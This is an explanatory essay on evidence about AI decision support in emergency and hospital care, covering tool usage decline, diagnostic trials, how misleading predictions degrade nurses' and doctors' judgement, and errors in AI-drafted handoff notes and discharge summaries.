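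This assumes that someone would have noticed the harm. In a Swiss trial of similar size, 94 patients had a serious adverse event within about two weeks of an emergency visit, none related to the study. Some of Rambam's 1,138 patients must also have got worse, so the count of zero probably covers only events that staff connected with SHAKED or that happened in the department. If a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion, sent the patient home and never heard what happened next, the study might not have counted any resulting harm. The results do make frequent, obvious harm unlikely. Ruling that out is a reasonable aim for a first test on live patients, and it is part of what DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting such early studies, is meant to cover.

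### How quickly use would fall during a shift

An odds ratio of 0.72 means that each extra hour multiplies the odds that a doctor opens the tool by 0.72, not that use falls by 28 percent an hour. The odds are the chance that a doctor opens the tool divided by the chance that they don't, so 68 percent use corresponds to odds of 0.68 ÷ 0.32, or 2.13. To convert the odds back to a percentage, we divide them by one plus the odds. The last column repeats the calculation with the two ends of the confidence interval.

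| Hours later | Odds of use | Share of use | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 68% | |
| 1 | 1.53 | 60% | 57–64% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 24–50% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 13% | 4–32% |

This curve is an illustration, not one the researchers observed. The 68 percent is the rate of use at the start of the study, when doctors were presumably at every stage of their shifts, not the rate at the start of a shift. If it was the average over an eight-hour shift, the same odds ratio would imply about 88 percent use in the first hour and 43 percent in the eighth. The calculation also assumes that each hour has the same effect, though doctors might use the tool steadily for six hours and then stop.

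Yesil blames the drop from 68 to 30 percent on tiredness during shifts, but that can't explain a decline over four weeks. The doctors started afresh each day, and unless the shifts changed, the fourth week had as many early hours on shift as the first. In terms of odds, the drop over the study was about as large as the effect of five extra hours on shift, and something else must have caused most of it.

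### Why doctors might have opened it less

Tiredness could plausibly explain the hourly decline, since the Sydney physicians made more prescribing errors after a short night's sleep. But the results include only hours on shift, with no measure of tiredness, and other things also change during a shift. A doctor who starts with no patients may have ten by mid-afternoon, all with phone calls and test results to deal with. Late in a shift, the doctor also spends more time arranging admissions and preparing to hand over, and has fewer undiagnosed patients. In the review by Born and colleagues, tools that staff had to look up rarely helped once there was a working diagnosis, so even a doctor who isn't tired might sensibly leave SHAKED closed at that stage.

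The decline over the weeks looks more like novelty wearing off, though other pilots had smaller drops. In *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, about 90 percent of survey respondents used the model every working day both early on and at the end, but the median number of prompts fell from 2.0 to 1.5 a day. People who answer such surveys are probably keener than average. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* used logs instead of a survey. Of 28 senior doctors in nine specialties, including emergency medicine, 18 used the model daily for a month and five stopped after trying it.

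Doctors may also stop using a tool because they have learned what they can from it. *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing* reports interviews with family doctors about software that helped them take patients off stomach-acid drugs. Most stopped using it after the study, and several said it offered little new once they had absorbed its main message. SHAKED covers far more conditions, but a doctor who has seen its advice on 20 patients with chest pain can probably guess what it will recommend for the next one. If an output matched what the doctor had already planned, the reviewers would count it as appropriate in their sample, even though it wasted the doctor's time.

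The radiology result suggests that doctors were choosing when to use SHAKED. If they would otherwise have opened it for half of their patients, an odds ratio of 2.98 means they opened it for about three quarters of those who needed a radiology consultation. They could have been judging well where the tool helps, since a request for a scan may benefit from a summary of the patient's history. They could also have been using it for convenience, if it saved them from writing the request.

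The hospital could test some of these explanations with data it probably already has. If novelty was the main cause, use in the first hour of a shift should have fallen from week to week. If workload was the main cause, doctors with many patients should have used SHAKED less than doctors with few patients at the same hour. If doctors were becoming more selective, the share of uses that changed a decision should have risen as total use fell. In that case, 30 percent could be a better level of use than 68 percent.

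Thirty percent is very high by the standards of older diagnostic software. *A Novel Use of an Electronic Differential Diagnosis Generator* (Burkett and Todd, 2023) describes a busy emergency department near Detroit that gave its clinicians Isabel Pro, a program that lists possible diagnoses for a set of symptoms. The department put a link on every desktop computer, trained the staff and sent monthly reminders. In six months, clinicians used the program for 107 patients, or about one in 500. Only seven of the 32 who answered a survey had used it. The others mostly said they forgot it was there, didn't think they needed it or found it disrupted their work.

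### When Swiss doctors had to use the software

Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested whether getting doctors to use an accurate tool improves their diagnoses, as it should if low use is the main obstacle. They studied the same program, Isabel Pro, in four Swiss emergency departments, each of which alternated between periods with and without the software in random order. The patients were adults with problems that are hard to diagnose, such as abdominal pain, fainting, an unexplained fever or vague symptoms like weakness. During the software periods, a study nurse entered the patient's details and main symptom in advance, then urged the doctor to finish the query straight after examining the patient, with at least two reminders if necessary.

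Doctors used the program for 519 of 559 patients (93 percent), but their diagnoses don't seem to have improved. The main outcome was a sign of a possible diagnostic problem within 14 days: the patient died, needed unplanned care, got a different diagnosis, or was unexpectedly moved from a ward to intensive care within a day of arriving. This happened to 18 percent of patients in both groups (100 of 559 with the software and 119 of 645 without). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.30. From a starting rate of 18 percent, that is compatible with anything from a fall to about 14 percent to a rise to about 23 percent.

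The combined outcome may hide a small benefit. A better list of diagnoses should have the most effect on how often the diagnosis later changed. It changed for 7.4 percent of patients with the software and 9.4 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. Unplanned care within a week was more common with the software, at 10 percent compared with 7 percent without it. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons and had mostly disappeared by 14 days. When specialists reviewed a sample of records, they found a missed chance to diagnose the patient correctly in 54 percent of those with a bad outcome and 4 percent of the rest. In nearly half of the bad outcomes, then, they found no diagnostic mistake that the software could have prevented.

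The trial offers some reassurance about the risk that a long list of suggestions, such as o1's in Boston, will lead cautious doctors to order more tests. With the software, doctors ordered CT scans for 40 percent of patients, compared with 38 percent without it. The difference disappeared after adjustment, and costs were about the same.

### How many errors the software could have caught

Isabel Pro had done well in tests. Hautz and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that its list included the right diagnosis 89 percent of the time. Marcin, Lüthi and colleagues (2023), in *Is language an issue?*, tested the German version before the trial and found the right diagnosis on the list for 88 percent of 50 textbook cases and 76 percent of 50 real emergency patients. But the lists averaged 38 diagnoses, and the right one was in the top three in only 37 percent of the 100 cases.

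The emergency doctors had diagnosed the 50 real patients correctly, so they hadn't needed help. Marcin and colleagues also tried 19 cases in which the first diagnosis had been wrong. The list included the right diagnosis for nine of them, and it was in the top five for four of those nine. The people who typed in the symptoms knew the correct diagnosis, which probably improved the results.

Together with the trial, these results give a rough upper limit on the software's benefit. Without the software, the diagnosis later changed for about nine patients in 100. If the list contained the right answer for nine in 19 of those patients, and doctors recognised it every time among 38 suggestions, the software would have prevented about four changes per 100 patients. If doctors noticed only the top five suggestions, it would have prevented about two, which happens to match the difference in the trial.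 Hautz and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a drop of five percentage points in the combined outcome, so, as in Copenhagen, the tool could hardly have reached the target even if everyone had used it perfectly.

Nineteen patients are too few to set a precise limit, and a current language model would probably catch more of these errors than Isabel Pro, which matches symptoms against a library of diseases. That would raise the limit but wouldn't remove the other obstacles Hautz and colleagues describe, such as interruptions and facts nobody has collected. The Swiss doctors also discussed every patient with a consultant, who may have caught some of the same errors as the software, so a department where junior doctors work alone at night might benefit more.

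A newer trial did test software based on a language model, but not in emergency care. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes how 82 physicians diagnosed complex rheumatology cases, some with a certified system called Prof. Valmed and others with ordinary search tools. The share of correct first diagnoses rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent with the system and from 23.3 to 35.0 percent with the search tools. The main difference was speed, since physicians took 94 seconds per case with the system and 206 with the search tools. The system therefore saves nearly two minutes for a rheumatologist who would otherwise have searched for an answer, but adds about a minute and a half for an emergency doctor who wouldn't have looked anything up.

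## Nurses given correct and misleading predictions

A wrong diagnosis is easy to pass over when it is number 23 on a list of 38, which may be one reason Isabel Pro seems to have done so little harm in the Swiss trial. Most risk models produce a single number, and a nurse who sees "4 percent" next to a patient's name can check it only against the patient. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested the effect of badly wrong numbers like that. They published the results in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025 and explained them for a wider audience in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

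### Ten patients and a red bar

About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten patients from old intensive care records, as if monitoring them remotely. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the display, which always showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results. The researchers compared four versions of it:

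- the patient's data with no AI
- the data plus an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- the data plus AI annotations that highlighted the relevant vital signs
- the data plus both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. The researchers knew which patients had gone on to have an emergency, so they counted high concern for those patients and low concern for the others as good performance. They reported the AI's effect as the change in concern relative to how well participants distinguished the two groups without AI.

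Suppose unaided participants rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of three points. If a correct prediction raises their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8, the increase of 1.8 points is 60 percent of the gap, so they have done 60 percent better. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 4, their usual rating for a non-emergency patient, they have done 100 percent worse.

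When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse, losing roughly all of their ability to tell the two kinds of patient apart. They did not necessarily get every case wrong. Participants also gave ratings rather than taking action, so the scores don't measure how many of them would have failed to call for help.

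On their own, the annotations helped and harmed in the same pattern as the predictions, but more weakly. Adding them to a prediction didn't significantly change the results, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away".

These percentages are the two ends of a range, and a typical prediction would have had a smaller effect. With only ten cases, each extreme reflects a few patients at most. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students. We can't convert those figures to the Ohio State scale, but they suggest that wrong advice often does less damage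 than the Ohio State extremes imply.

### Why easy cases went wrong

The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own. Yet when an easy case came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently rated emergencies as non-emergencies and non-emergencies as emergencies.

If unaided participants already rate an obvious emergency at 8.5 out of 10, a correct prediction can raise the rating by at most 1.5 points, but a misleading one can lower it by several. An algorithm's errors can therefore worsen people's ratings most on the cases they find easiest. This probably explains some of the imbalance between the gains and the losses, but it doesn't explain why participants gave up a judgement they could make well.

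It also makes the algorithm's accuracy a poor guide to the team's. Two models could each be wrong about one patient in ten, with one failing on patients who confuse everyone and the other on patients whom any nurse would recognise as ill. Nurses should be able to correct the second model's errors, but if they follow its predictions anyway, it does more harm than the first, because they would have judged those patients correctly without it.

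### How an average hides missed emergencies

A hospital that tested only the average effect of these predictions could easily conclude that they were safe. To see how, take the middle of each published range, a gain of 60 percent and a loss of 108 percent, and pretend that every prediction is either fully helpful or fully misleading. If *h* is the share of helpful predictions, then:

Average change = (60 × *h*) − (108 × (1 − *h*))

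The average change in performance is zero when *h*, the share of predictions that are helpful, is 108 ÷ 168, or about 64 percent. Above that share, average performance improves. The threshold is 59 percent using the most favourable ends of the two ranges and 69 percent using the least favourable.

Suppose nurses call for help when their concern is 6 or higher. Working alone, they rate 95 of 100 emergencies at 7 and the other five at 5, so they miss five. They rate patients without an emergency at 3.9 on average, which keeps the average gap between the two groups at three points. In an emergency, a helpful prediction raises their concern by 1.8 points, enough to catch any of the five they would have missed, while a misleading one lowers it by about 3.2 points, enough to make them miss any of the 100. They therefore miss exactly the emergencies that come with a misleading prediction.

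| Helpful predictions | Average change in performance | Missed emergencies per 100 (5 without AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% worse | 50 |
| 64% | about zero | 36 |
| 80% | 26% better | 20 |
| 90% | 43% better | 10 |
| 95% | 52% better | 5 |
| 98% | 57% better | 2 |

When the AI's accuracy is between 64 and 95 percent, nurses' average performance improves, but they miss more emergencies than they would alone. At 90 percent accuracy, their average performance is 43 percent better, but they miss twice as many emergencies. Most of the improvement comes from patients whose rating rises from 7 to 8.8, for whom the nurse would have called for help anyway.

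The table assumes that misleading predictions are equally common for all patients. Suppose one patient in ten has an emergency, and the model's predictions are misleading for 30 percent of emergencies but only 5 percent of other patients. Then 92.5 percent of its predictions are helpful and the average is 47 percent better, but nurses miss 30 percent of emergencies.

Because the example uses the extreme effects throughout, 64 percent isn't an estimate of how accurate a hospital's model needs to be. Nurses also overrule predictions some of the time. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives a formula that allows for this:

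Error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − clinician accuracy)

Reliance is the probability that the clinician follows the AI. If the AI catches 90 percent of emergencies, nurses alone catch 95 percent, and nurses follow the AI 80 percent of the time, together they miss nine emergencies in 100, while the AI alone would miss ten. Overruling the AI at random therefore hardly helps. To do much better, nurses have to overrule it more often when it is wrong than when it is right, which the Ohio State participants couldn't reliably do.

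Tajima also estimates that a novice doing complex work needs an AI that is at least 89 percent accurate to keep errors below 10 percent. That figure is less useful than the formula, because the data on reliance came from members of the public guessing whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with the same averaging problem. In it, 623 members of the public tried to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 pictures, and the AI was right about ten of them. Among people who also got a language model's explanation of the AI's answer, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Their accuracy over all 12 pictures rose by 7.7 points, so the average alone would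 make the tool look like a success.

### Did the prediction save effort or change what people saw?

The Ohio State experiment can show over-reliance because it included a condition without AI. Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. Their follow-up analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong. They reject the idea that participants were being lazy, saving effort because they were busy, or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

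AI Frontiers gives a hypothetical example of a nurse on a night shift whose dashboard labels a patient "low risk", although the patient's heart rate has been rising slowly for hours. One explanation is that the nurse saves effort by relying on the label and doesn't check the heart rate. The researchers' explanation is that the nurse could check it and still go wrong, because a slow rise looks harmless in a patient labeled low risk. This would be a kind of anchoring bias.

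The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If nurses are saving effort, a hospital could give them more time or make the data easier to check. If the prediction changes how nurses interpret the data, telling a conscientious nurse to double-check may do very little, and the hospital would do better to delay the prediction until the nurse has formed an opinion.

Evidence on timing fits the researchers' account. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned doctors and members of the public to see the AI's answer either before or after making their own diagnosis. In both groups, those who saw it first did worse when it was wrong. But this result also fits the effort account, because people who have to answer first can't skip the work.

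Other findings favour the effort account. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. The Ohio State students took part through an activity linked to a course, with no real patient at stake, so they had some reason to take a shortcut. That would be hard to detect from concern ratings alone.

An undergraduate who has seen few critically ill patients might also follow the software because they reasonably think it is more accurate than they are. If it is right nine times in ten and the student seven times in ten, following it is sensible, even though it will mislead the student one time in ten. A single case is not enough to tell whether a student followed the software for this reason or without thinking.

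People may also notice that advice is bad and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 written cases each, with AI recommendations that were wrong slightly more than half the time. The participants trusted the wrong recommendations less but still accepted 50 percent of them, compared with about 84 percent of the correct ones, even though they lost points for accepting bad advice and learned after every case whether the AI had been right. The study had no group without AI, so some participants might have made the same mistakes alone. Still, it suggests that vague doubt often isn't enough to make someone reject a recommendation.

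All of these explanations could be partly right. Researchers could try to separate them by asking participants afterwards about individual facts, such as how worrying they found the patient's heart rate. If the prediction changed how participants saw the case, they should remember that the heart rate rose but describe the rise as less serious. If they were saving effort, many shouldn't remember it at all.

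### Would experienced nurses on a ward do better?

Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, far too few to show whether experience protects people from bad predictions. Morey, Rayo and Woods write that studies have found that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Other experiments suggest that experience helps, but not enough to rely on.

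*Augmentation or erosion*, another review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. For very experienced radiologists, it fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, but they still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly.

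Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while the students deferred to it more. The physicians' steady accuracy offers little reassurance, because without AI their first answer was right only 11.5 percent of the time, which left few correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change. The students' greater deference is better evidence that experience matters. Even the physicians deferred more when the AI's answer and explanation came first.

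The experiment also left out most of a nurse's working conditions, and it is hard to say whether that makes the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. A nurse on a ward can look at the patient, and a grey face or laboured breathing might immediately show that a "low risk" prediction was wrong. But the participants had no other patients and no interruptions, and a busier nurse might have less chance to notice a problem. Nurses who have seen hundreds of false alarms might also barely look at the red bar, much as Copenhagen's dispatchers had reason to discount their alerts.

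The researchers deliberately included cases where the AI did well and cases where it did badly, as part of an approach they call joint activity testing. The results therefore show how much harm a misleading prediction can do, but not how often a nurse would see one, which a hospital also needs to know.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Training in the limits of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent consulted them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted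 errors into three of the six recommendations.

The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given correct ones, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. That difference is averaged over six cases, but the recommendations contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points per flawed case. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice.

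Doctors in a simulated intensive care room in London resisted bad advice much better. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 physicians to choose drug doses for a manikin with sepsis, before and after seeing what they believed was an AI's recommendation (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). In two of the six scenarios, the recommended dose was dangerous. The physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the dangerous recommendations from taking effect, or 92 percent counting the cases where they asked for a senior opinion.

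This was easier than real work because the dangerous doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the physicians had already committed to a dose of their own. Festor and colleagues tracked the eyes of half the physicians, who looked at dangerous recommendations more than safe ones but didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor to investigate. They seem to have recognised the mistake from what they already knew, which would be harder with a dose that was only moderately wrong.

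The physicians also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. If five in every 100 recommendations were dangerous, they would stop about four of those five, along with 28 of the 95 safe ones. They may have stopped some safe recommendations because they reasonably preferred a different dose, but a hospital would still lose part of the tool's benefit. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, found a similar trade-off in data from an experiment on art, where the people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

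Doctors can do more with advice than accept or reject it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for patients with complicated sepsis. A panel of five specialists had already rated every option. Physicians who saw a single recommendation from an AI model chose one of the best treatments 56.3 percent of the time. They would have done so only 31.8 percent of the time if they had always followed the recommendation.

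When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment close to it, for instance keeping the suggested amount of fluid but changing the drugs that raise blood pressure. These plans were much more likely to be among the best than plans further from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Showing physicians which treatments to avoid, which leaves more of the reasoning to them, worked less well, with a success rate of 42.9 percent.

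Physicians chose one of the best treatments 47.1 percent of the time without advice and 56.3 percent of the time with it. The improvement could be due to chance, but it is surprising that such poor advice did no detectable harm overall, since testing the model alone would have led us to expect worse decisions. Some over-reliance remained. Physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent without advice, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. The 56.3 percent is an average, so it may include patients for whom the physician gave up a better plan.

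## AI-drafted handoff notes and discharge documents

A handoff is the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient from one clinician or team to another. A nurse who doubts a risk prediction can check the patient's heart rate, but a doctor who takes over 12 patients at the end of a colleague's shift hasn't met any of them and mostly knows what the colleague thought to mention. An emergency patient may go through three handoffs in a day, from the ambulance crew to the department, from one shift to the next, and from the department to a ward. Patients who go home instead take a discharge document with them. Hospitals have started using language models to draft handoff notes and discharge documents, usually on the condition that a clinician checks them.

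### What gets lost between clinicians

Handoffs lose a lot of information even without software. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* cites reports that 30 to 45 percent of emergency handoffs leave out something essential. On internal medicine wards, *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* found that almost half of the essential information was missing.

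Researchers often count omissions with a checklist. *Prospective Observational Multisite Study of Handover in the Emergency Department* (Ehlers, Seidel and colleagues, 2021) did this for 721 handovers from ambulance crews in Germany. A count like this doesn't show how much each omission matters. Leaving out a normal pulse may just save time. But suppose a patient's upper blood pressure reading was 85 in the ambulance and rose to 115 after a litre of fluid. If nobody mentions the 85, the next doctor sees a normal number on the monitor and has no reason to think the patient could collapse again.

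A doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis is even easier to lose in a handoff than a number. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a review, notes that the ward takes over the emergency doctor's reasoning and unfinished tests along with the patient. It also warns of diagnostic momentum, in which a tentative diagnosis comes to look settled as it passes from one clinician to the next. *Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers* cites research that physicians rarely admit uncertainty, and that expressions of it vary so much between people that they cause misunderstandings. For example, "probably pneumonia" might mean a 90 percent chance to one doctor and a 60 percent chance to another.

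The receiver can recover some of this by asking questions. "Why did she need a litre of fluid?" reminds the first doctor of the blood pressure they forgot to mention. *Medical handovers*, a paper on intensive care, criticises standard handover formats for treating the conversation as a one-way transmission, even though the incoming physician helps build the account of the patient. In the internal medicine study, receivers asked questions but rarely summarised what they had heard, which would have given senders a chance to correct misunderstandings.

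The harm from bad handoffs is harder to estimate. The internal medicine study repeats a claim that they cause 80 percent of serious medical errors, while the emergency study states in its introduction that they may play a part in more than half of reported incidents. Neither figure deserves much weight, because nearly every hospital patient goes through several handoffs, and anyone investigating an incident can probably find a flawed one.

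### The I-PASS programme

Better evidence comes from a programme that tried to improve handoffs and counted errors before and after. I-PASS is a memory aid for what a handoff should contain:

- illness severity
- patient summary
- action list
- situational awareness, including what might go wrong
- synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back

Hospitals introduced I-PASS to trainee doctors along with teaching and an electronic handoff tool. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable adverse events, meaning avoidable injuries caused by care, fell by 30 percent. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* puts the fall in errors at 26 percent and gives starting rates of 24 errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions. The programme was therefore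 associated with about six fewer errors and one fewer injury per 100 admissions.

That's a large benefit for something so cheap, though it was found in children's wards and, as with the sepsis alerts, the accompanying teaching may explain some of it. Better handoffs also don't always lead to measurably healthier patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 2022) analysed 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine quality measures had improved 18 months later, but readmissions and complications hadn't changed significantly. The study may have been too small to detect a change in rare complications, or the details missing from earlier handoffs may not have mattered much for those patients.

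The last item on the list is the one that an AI-written note can't supply, because it needs two people.

### AI notes that scored higher and seemed less safe

Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, tested AI handoff notes for patients moving from a New York emergency department to a ward. Rule-based software copied test results, vital signs and medications into a template, and a small language model, Llama 2, wrote the history, possible diagnoses and plan. Three senior emergency physicians compared the AI's note with the physician's original for 50 past cases, and the team also scored the notes with automatic text metrics.

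| | AI notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2, overlap with a reference note (0 to 1) | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| SCALE, support in the source notes | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Correctness, rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness, rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety, rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The AI scored higher on both automatic measures but lower on all three human ratings. This could happen with ROUGE-2 because it counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share. If the reference is "no evidence of bleeding on scan", a note with "evidence of bleeding on scan" matches four of the five pairs despite meaning the opposite, while a correct note with "scan clear" matches none.

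The reference notes also gave the AI an advantage. Hartman and colleagues spent 200 hours improving the physicians' notes to train the model, then scored both the AI's and the physicians' notes against the improved versions. The model had been trained on that style, while the physicians had written in shorthand for colleagues.

SCALE checks whether the source notes support each statement, but physicians often added things they knew that weren't in those notes. A doctor who writes "daughter says he's much more confused than usual" may be passing on the most useful fact in the handoff, and SCALE would mark it as unsupported.

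Most of the AI's errors looked minor, and its few invented facts posed little or no risk. Its omissions and faulty logic posed more risk. Three physicians rated the overall safety of each note. Of their 150 ratings for the 50 AI notes, 11 were a 2, the second most dangerous level, compared with one for the physician-written notes. Those 11 ratings came from between four and 11 AI notes. The raters judged no note life-threatening, but with only 50 notes, the rule of three allows a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

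These ratings assumed that the AI's note would reach the ward unedited, which was never the plan. Llama 2 is also far behind current models. Kornblith (2025) reports a test of the stronger GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, in which 42 percent of its summaries contained invented information and 47 percent left out something relevant. The average potential for harm was again low. GPT-4 is now old too, so neither study is a good basis for estimating how many errors a new model would make. Hartman and colleagues' study still shows that a text score can rank two sets of notes in the opposite order from the people who would use them.

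### A trial in a children's emergency department

If clinicians reliably caught the errors in AI drafts, the quality of those drafts would matter mostly for clinicians' workload. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial from October 2026 that tested whether clinicians catch these errors in live discharges. Researchers randomised 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department. For one group, clinicians assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote drafts, which clinicians reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

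Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which sounds like careful checking. But what they fixed depended heavily on the type of error.

| Error in the AI draft | Found in drafts | Fixed | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

With 22 errors of each type, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 60 to 95 percent for additions and 11 to 50 percent for abbreviations. They are calculated as if every error were independent, which isn't quite right if one draft contained several. Still, the difference between the two types is too large for chance alone to explain.

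None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but only 58 of those records began as AI drafts, so the true rate among such records could still be as high as about one in 20. Families understood their child's care about equally well in both groups (difference −0.01, confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). If that scale runs from zero to one, the trial rules out a large effect on understanding but not a modest one in either direction. About a quarter of the randomised children are missing from the analysis, and if families who were hard to reach also understood less, the trial could overstate understanding in both groups.

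The trial therefore found neither a benefit for families nor serious harm, and it didn't follow children's health in the longer term. Its more useful result is that abbreviations made up 16 of the 20 errors that got past the clinicians, even though a benchmark that counts errors in drafts would treat the two types as equally common. Halving either type would raise the draft's accuracy by the same amount. But if clinicians kept correcting each type at the same rate, halving the unsupported additions would remove two errors from the final records, while halving the abbreviation errors would remove eight.

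### Why a wrong abbreviation is hard to see

The clinician who reviews a discharge document has usually met the child. If the draft mentions a chest X-ray that nobody took, it conflicts with what the clinician remembers, and experts are good at noticing such conflicts.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation usually still fits the record. Suppose a doctor listens to a wheezy four-year-old's chest and types "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, and the model expands it to "bowel sounds normal". Normal bowel sounds are an ordinary finding in a child's record, and the doctor may well have examined the abdomen too. The draft no longer contains "BS", so nothing on the page shows that the model interpreted an abbreviation. To find the mistake, the doctor would have to reopen the original note and compare it with the draft line by line, probably while someone is asking about another patient.

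The clinicians may also have noticed some of these errors and left them in. "Bowel sounds normal" is unlikely to harm anyone, and a doctor with a full waiting room could reasonably leave it. This would fit the absence of serious discrepancies. The published figures don't show which errors clinicians missed and which they tolerated, but the researchers could have asked the clinicians.

Expanding abbreviations is risky because some matter much more than others. "MS" can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, which are very different drugs. Expanding such shorthand correctly has long been difficult for software. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by telling the model to leave ambiguous abbreviations alone, or by showing the original letters beside each expansion so that the doctor can check it.

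Clinicians do correct details in other settings. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts that software produces from recorded consultations and found that clinicians often changed names, drug doses and test details. They also spent effort turning paragraphs into lists and moving text between headings. Studies of edits can't detect errors that nobody noticed, because those errors leave no edit. The paediatric trial could find them because its researchers checked the text that remained after editing.

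### Summaries that doctors preferred to their colleagues'

The case for AI drafts rests partly on the poor quality of the documents clinicians write. Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays, about half with the clinician's original discharge summary and half with one written by GPT-4o mini. Twelve doctors, who didn't know which was which, judged whether they would sign each one. They approved 92 percent of the AI summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70 percent of the clinicians'.

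They also thought the AI summaries were less likely to cause harm. In *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (2026), Yesil reports that 26.2 percent of the AI summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1 percent of the clinicians' summaries. For follow-up plans, the figures were 26.8 and 51.5 percent. These large differences make it hard to argue that errors in AI drafts are a reason for hospitals to keep AI away from discharge summaries.

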